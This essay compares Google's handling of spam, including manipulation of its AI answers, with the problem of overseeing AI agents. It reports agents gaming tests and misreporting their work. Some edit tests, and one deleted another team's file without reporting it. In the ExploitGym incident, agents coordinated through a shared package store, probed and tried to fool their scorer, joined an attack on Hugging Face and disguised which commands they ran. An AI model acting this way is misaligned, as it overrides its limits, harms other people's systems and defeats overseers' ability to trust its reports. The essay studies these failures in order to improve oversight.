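Google's definition of spam used to cover only attempts to make content rank highly. This left a gap, because a page can influence an AI answer without ranking well in the search results below it. Search Engine Roundtable also reported in January 2025 that sites Google had penalized with manual actions could still appear in AI Overviews.

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Google presented the change as a clarification that its spam policies "apply to all of Google Search" (PPC Land, 2026), and it added no new rules on particular tactics. The penalties are the same as for other spam.

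Google's first spam update after the change finished on June 26. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* noted that Google hadn't said how it would enforce the new wording or distinguish earned mentions from engineered ones. Google doesn't seem to have published any count of penalties for manipulating AI answers since then.

Google's spam updates came faster as the year went on. The June update came roughly three months after the March one. The August update, which hit many sites full of machine-written pages, followed about eight weeks later, and the September update came 37 days after that. Three gaps are too few to establish a trend, and Google hasn't said that AI answers were the reason for the pace.

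In October, Google also told publishers that it was "critical" to check AI-written text for accuracy before publishing it. Errors in such text can now spread further because Google's own AI answers may repeat them.

### Companies that put themselves first

Many companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own at the top. When a user asks an AI model for a recommendation, the model finds a ready-made ranking that matches the question. Google warned against such lists in spring 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

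The SEO consultant Lily Ray measured how often Google's AI answers recommend a company when they cite a list in which it ranks itself first. Across 100 queries about business software, 83% of the answers that cited such a list didn't recommend the company that wrote it (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Google could therefore use a company's list as a source and recommend only its competitors.

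Ray, who works with companies that Google has penalised, has a commercial interest in warning others. The 17% figure also lacks a baseline. If Google would have recommended these companies in only 5% of answers without the lists, 17% would be a large gain from one article. The 38% drop in citations could come from a measure against such lists or from an ordinary change in how Google selects pages.

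Even so, these lists are probably among the easier kinds of manipulation to counter, because the web address shows that the company ranked first wrote the list itself. Checking the address wouldn't work on the Chinese network's articles, which come from accounts that pose as news outlets or experts.

Google's John Mueller said in October that lists aren't spam in themselves but that a strategy built on thousands of them is risky. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he compared the latest tricks to keyword stuffing and white text on a white background, which worked until search engines learned to recognise them. His summary of the past is fair, but search engines could spot white text by reading a page's code, whereas a fluent recommendation on a forum looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it.

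### Tracing and correcting an answer

When an ordinary search returns a spam page, engineers can compare its ranking signals with those of the page below it. An AI answer is harder to trace because its links show some of the pages the model was given, but not which one led to a particular claim.

An engineer could test a suspect page by generating the answer several times with the page and several times without it. The repetition matters because the answers vary. When Tang and colleagues put the same question to the same assistant three times, the three answers all named the client or all omitted it in only 71% of cases. If an assistant recommends a dubious descaler in nine answers out of ten with the page and in one out of ten without it, the page is almost certainly responsible, but the engineer still doesn't know why the model relied on it.

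The test fails when many pages make the same claim. In Tang and colleagues' study, Wenxin's answers described one bicycle brand as "king" of its market, and 51 of the 98 references for those answers had the brand or that ranking in their titles. Removing any one of these 51 references would probably not have changed the answers.

| Task | Ordinary results | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the page responsible | visible in the list | may be one of several linked pages, or not linked at all |
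| Find out why the system used it | compare readable signals | harder, because learned models both find the pages and write the text |
| Correct the error | adjust a signal or demote the page | keep the page from the model, or change the model |
| Check the correction | reuse raters' stored judgements of each page | judge newly written text each time |

The simplest correction is to keep bad pages from reaching the model, and AI answers at Google and elsewhere still depend on the older spam systems to do that. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's rankings, according to testimony in the remedies ruling. OpenAI began building its own index because of quality problems with outside search providers, so it presumably needs its own spam defences too.

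An AI system may keep citing a page after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing them four days later. Stored copies or an outdated index could explain the delay.

Demoting a page is also a poor remedy when one planted comment sits in an otherwise useful discussion. Google could ignore the comment and keep the rest, much as it ignores links marked nofollow, but it would first have to recognise the comment as planted. Penalising the company the comment praises would be a stronger deterrent, but a rival could then plant praise to get that company penalised, just as people bought bad links to other sites when Penguin still demoted sites for having them. Google hasn't said which of these it would do.

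## How far the record carries over to overseeing AI systems

Marketers who plant forum comments game AI systems from outside, much as link buyers gamed Google. AI systems also cheat on their own tasks without any outsider's involvement. Developers train them to score well on tests, then use other tests to decide whether to release them. Google had the same problem when it tuned its ranking on raters' scores, except that an AI system may itself look for weaknesses in the test.

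### When the AI system does the cheating

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a programming agent asked to fix a bug might instead edit the test that detects it.

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. They come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

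| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between top and bottom suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating. But the rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, and all but one model cheated. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Most such figures are probably too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that checks the agents' transcripts can miss cases.

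A much more elaborate case began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes what followed.

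Agents meant to be isolated found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Submitting the flag would apparently have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

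About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Spammers probe Google for much the same reason, and some of the methods are similar. Agents set "tripwires" that would reveal how the scorer behaved, then recruited other agents to end their own runs and trigger the tripwires. Spammers similarly sacrifice throwaway sites to learn how Google's ranking system behaves.

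### Four ways for a measure to fail

People have compared AI's problems with those of the online world before. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses case studies of Goodhart's law and argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) allows a more precise comparison by distinguishing four ways in which relying on a measure can spoil it.

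| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Search | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | tuning to raters rewards their mistakes as well as their good judgement | the answer a scoring model likes best is usually worse than its score suggests |
| Extremal | the measure works in the ordinary range but not far outside it | maximising clicks would fill the results with click-bait | heavy training against a scoring model eventually makes answers worse |
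| Causal | the operator's own action changes the measure without changing what it stands for | putting a page first earns it clicks | rewarding long answers adds length without adding information |
| Adversarial | somebody with other goals exploits the measure | spammers build link farms | agents generate the flag without breaking into the program |

Regressional failure is unavoidable but fairly mild. Suppose a measured score is true quality plus random error, both following a bell curve. If an answer scores some amount above average, its expected true advantage is that amount multiplied by

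$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Picking a higher-scoring answer still helps. With extremal failure, pushing the score higher can lead to worse answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is also harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

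Different kinds of failure need different remedies. More careful rating reduces regressional error. Limiting how far the system optimizes the score helps with extremal failure, and experiments such as Google's correction for a result's position help with causal failure. Secrecy and penalties help only when somebody is exploiting the measure. Many real cases mix several kinds of failure. A keyword stuffer, for example, is an adversary who pushes the keyword count far beyond the range in which it indicates relevance.

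### How hard to push an imperfect measure

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly for the reward model's score. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

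In one experiment, a language model wrote many answers to the same prompt and the small reward model picked its favourite. The true score of the chosen answers followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone, but the small model's score is still rising, so a developer who looks only at that score can't tell when to stop.

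Google's analysts raised a similar worry, that the link between the IS score and search usage might not hold for larger changes. But they could watch real usage as a second measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra human judgement helps. If people compare $M$ pairs of answers, and training can move the model a distance $d$, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

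$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ d^2)}$$

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, so the possible gain rises by about 25%. A developer with a hundred times the data can therefore optimise only somewhat harder. Experiments with reward models of several sizes fitted this pattern closely.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimizing too hard for a measure is useless or harmful depends on how large the measure's rare errors are. Very large errors, even if rare, tend to make it harmful. This gives some support to Google's use of logarithms and flattened curves, which limit how much one wildly inflated signal can add to a page's score.

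In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. The ExploitGym agents did try to manipulate their scorer, so a smooth curve fitted to weaker models may predict current agents' behavior poorly.

### Gaming and real improvement

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and three colleagues modelled what happens when people change themselves to suit a rule. The operator chooses a classifier $f$, and each person, starting with features $x$, moves to whatever features $y$ give the highest value of

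$$f(y) - c(x, y)$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. The operator should therefore choose a rule that will work after everyone has responded to it.

Suppose a search engine wants to list sites that deserve at least 60 points. A listing is worth $1,000 to a site, and tricks that add one point cost $100. Any site that deserves between 50 and 60 points will pay to reach 60. If the search engine raises the cutoff to 70, only sites that deserve 60 or more can afford to reach it, so the list is correct again. But an honest site that deserves 62 now has to spend $800 on tricks to get a listing it already deserved.

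In this model every change is gaming, because what a site deserves depends on its original features. Later work, including *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) by Miller, Milli and Hardt, separates gaming from improvement. A shop improves by rewriting a confusing page but not by buying links. A rule encourages improvement only if it rewards things that make a page better. Identifying those takes more than finding features that good pages happen to share, which is what Panda's classifier did.

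The same distinction applies to an AI agent, which can pass a test by doing the task or by fooling the scorer. If the task is impossible, only fooling the scorer can work. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cites METR's estimate that the task was impossible for about 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs. Developers could give honest agents a way to score well by removing impossible tasks, or by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports that it can't do one. Search engines rarely have such an easy option, because only one shop can rank first for "dresses", even if every shop is honest.

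### Keep parts that people can read and correct

Google kept most of its ranking in formulas its engineers could read, so they could trace a bad result to one signal and adjust it. The nearest equivalent in an AI agent is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with this reasoning and used them to work out why the agents had joined the attack.

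Google's signals add up to the page's score, whereas an agent's written reasoning may not determine its action, and correcting a sentence of that reasoning wouldn't fix the agent. The rest of the transcript isn't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice, but an agent that hid something important might be harder to catch.

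This lesson applies better to the ordinary software around the model, such as permissions, spending limits and logs. The agents could exchange messages because the package store didn't keep its users apart. Engineers can fix that without understanding the model, just as Google limited the damage RankBrain could do by letting it reorder only the top 20 or 30 pages. But closing one channel may not be enough, because the agents had also set up other, less important message boards.

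### Test on measures kept out of training

Google tuned its ranking on the same kind of ratings it used to compare itself with Bing, which probably made its lead look larger than it was. Textbooks now warn AI developers against the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging a finished model by human opinions that weren't used to train it, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data.

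But a private test stops being independent once a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that all truly cheat in 10% of runs, and chance typically moves a test result by 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured cheating rates will be about 7% on average. If the company releases the version with that result and publishes the figure, it will understate the model's cheating rate by about 3 points, even though no one trained on the test. The company could avoid this by testing the chosen version again on tasks it had not used to make the choice.

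New tasks don't help if the judges share a blind spot, as Google's raters did with technical queries. Human inspectors and language models can both miss cheating, for example. Efroni addresses this by planting loopholes in the tasks whose use software can reliably detect. This gives a trustworthy count, but only of the planted loopholes. An agent might instead find one that the test's designer didn't know about.

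### Neutralise before punishing

When Google began ignoring bad links instead of demoting sites for them, honest sites had less to fear from attacks and mistakes. An AI developer can likewise close a loophole and give no credit for work that used it, without penalising the agent. Misjudging honest work then does little harm. A model that loses reward during training whenever a detector catches it cheating can also learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

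The best argument against this approach also comes from search. Link buying fell only modestly while Yandex ignored links for some searches, but far more sites cut back once it penalised buyers. Threats also seem to work on AI models, up to a point. Kouremetis reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% with measures that included instructions listing forbidden behaviour and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still cheated under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

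A penalty also can't deter an agent that has nothing to lose. The ExploitGym agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, because they expected the scorer to fail them. Some of the poisoned agents then took part in risky experiments to benefit the others. A spammer with a throwaway site similarly has little to lose from a penalty.

When agents can see one another's work, the developer needs to remove a rejected cheat from the shared record as well as deny it credit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat to "rejected", most agents still copied it. Google doesn't have to hide bought links, because people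 who see one can't tell from the page whether it works.

### Save human review for severe cases

Google's reviewers penalised only a tiny share of the web's spam, but their findings helped engineers improve automatic detection, and site owners could appeal. METR has proposed something similar for AI. It wants companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. NIST, the US standards agency, already has people check each successful case of cheating that its software detects in tests.

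The ExploitGym investigation shows how hard this is for a large incident. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. To read all 1,300 transcripts themselves in that time, each would have had to finish about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. Instead, they had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. Commenters in the forum discussion quote METR's own example of an analysis agent that failed to make clear how deceptive another agent's behaviour had been. METR had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, a model that had played a small part in the incident.

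Some commenters also objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI decided which days and questions it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't test the unreleased model behind most of the activity. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from allowing such investigations, but stands by its conclusions. It also notes that OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data. The investigators still had much better access than Google has given any penalised site owner.

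Appeals are harder to carry over to AI. A site owner knows what is on the site and has a reason to challenge a mistake. An AI agent has no comparable standing, and its developer may want an accusation against it dropped whether or not it is true. An appeal makes more sense for the people affected, such as a customer whose work a monitor has stopped, or a developer that thinks an outside tester has wrongly counted honest runs as cheating. In both cases, someone other than whoever made the original decision should review the evidence, which Google's reconsideration requests don't guarantee.

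### Expect an answer to every fix

Search engines gave less weight to repeated words, so spammers built link farms. When search engines dealt with link farms, spammers turned to links from trusted sites. AI models also shift tactics. In Kouremetis's experiment, the instructions against cheating began with a ban on searching the internet for solutions. The cheating that remained moved from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

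Some fixes do last. The nofollow attribute still protects Google's rankings two decades after its introduction, because it removes the benefit of every comment link. A rule against one method of cheating is much easier to get round. An AI developer should therefore prefer changing what earns the reward to adding another prohibition to the instructions. For example, the developer could keep the answers on a computer that the agent can't reach.

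AI developers also have an advantage over search engines, because a trained model generally doesn't carry lessons from one task to the next, whereas spammers learn from every failure. The advantage shrinks when agents can communicate. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat than agents that had seen none (70% against 32%). The ExploitGym message board gave agents a shared memory that their developer hadn't intended.

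### Where the comparison breaks

Google can restore a page's rank when it finds a mistake. That doesn't repay the owner for months of lost business, but the search results are soon as good as before. An AI agent's mistakes may be impossible to undo, such as when it deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong account. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people have reported online, and a language model rated 3.4% of them as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a small mistake, so we can't infer much from the percentage about agents in general. But unless a great many of these people are mistaken or lying, agents have already caused some harm this serious.

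Google could release an update, measure the damage and correct it later, and did so repeatedly, but that is a bad plan for overseeing an AI agent that controls something important. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. Limits on what such agents can do without approval matter more than quick correction afterwards.

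Spammers are also outside the search engine, so Google can't read their plans, retrain them or switch them off. An AI developer can do all three to a model, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model after the Hugging Face attack. But the agents used OpenAI's package store to organise themselves, whereas spammers don't run on Google's own computers.

A ranking system doesn't plan or behave differently when someone is testing it. If Google runs the same version on the same query and index, a rater sees essentially what a searcher would see, so Google can use old queries to predict fairly well how a change will work in practice. An agent that recognises a test can behave well there and differently elsewhere. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test, and much of what they did was a response to what they thought the scorer would check. So even a large set of test results may be weaker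 evidence about an agent than Google's 15,000 rated queries are about its ranking system.

Search engines also had much more time to respond. Google set up its page quality team around 2008 and released Panda in 2011, and it once left Penguin's list of demoted sites unchanged for almost two years. Site owners suffered from the delays, but the web kept working. The ExploitGym agents found a general way to cheat in four hours. Within three days of the first message, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, so a monthly review would have come too late to stop any of it.
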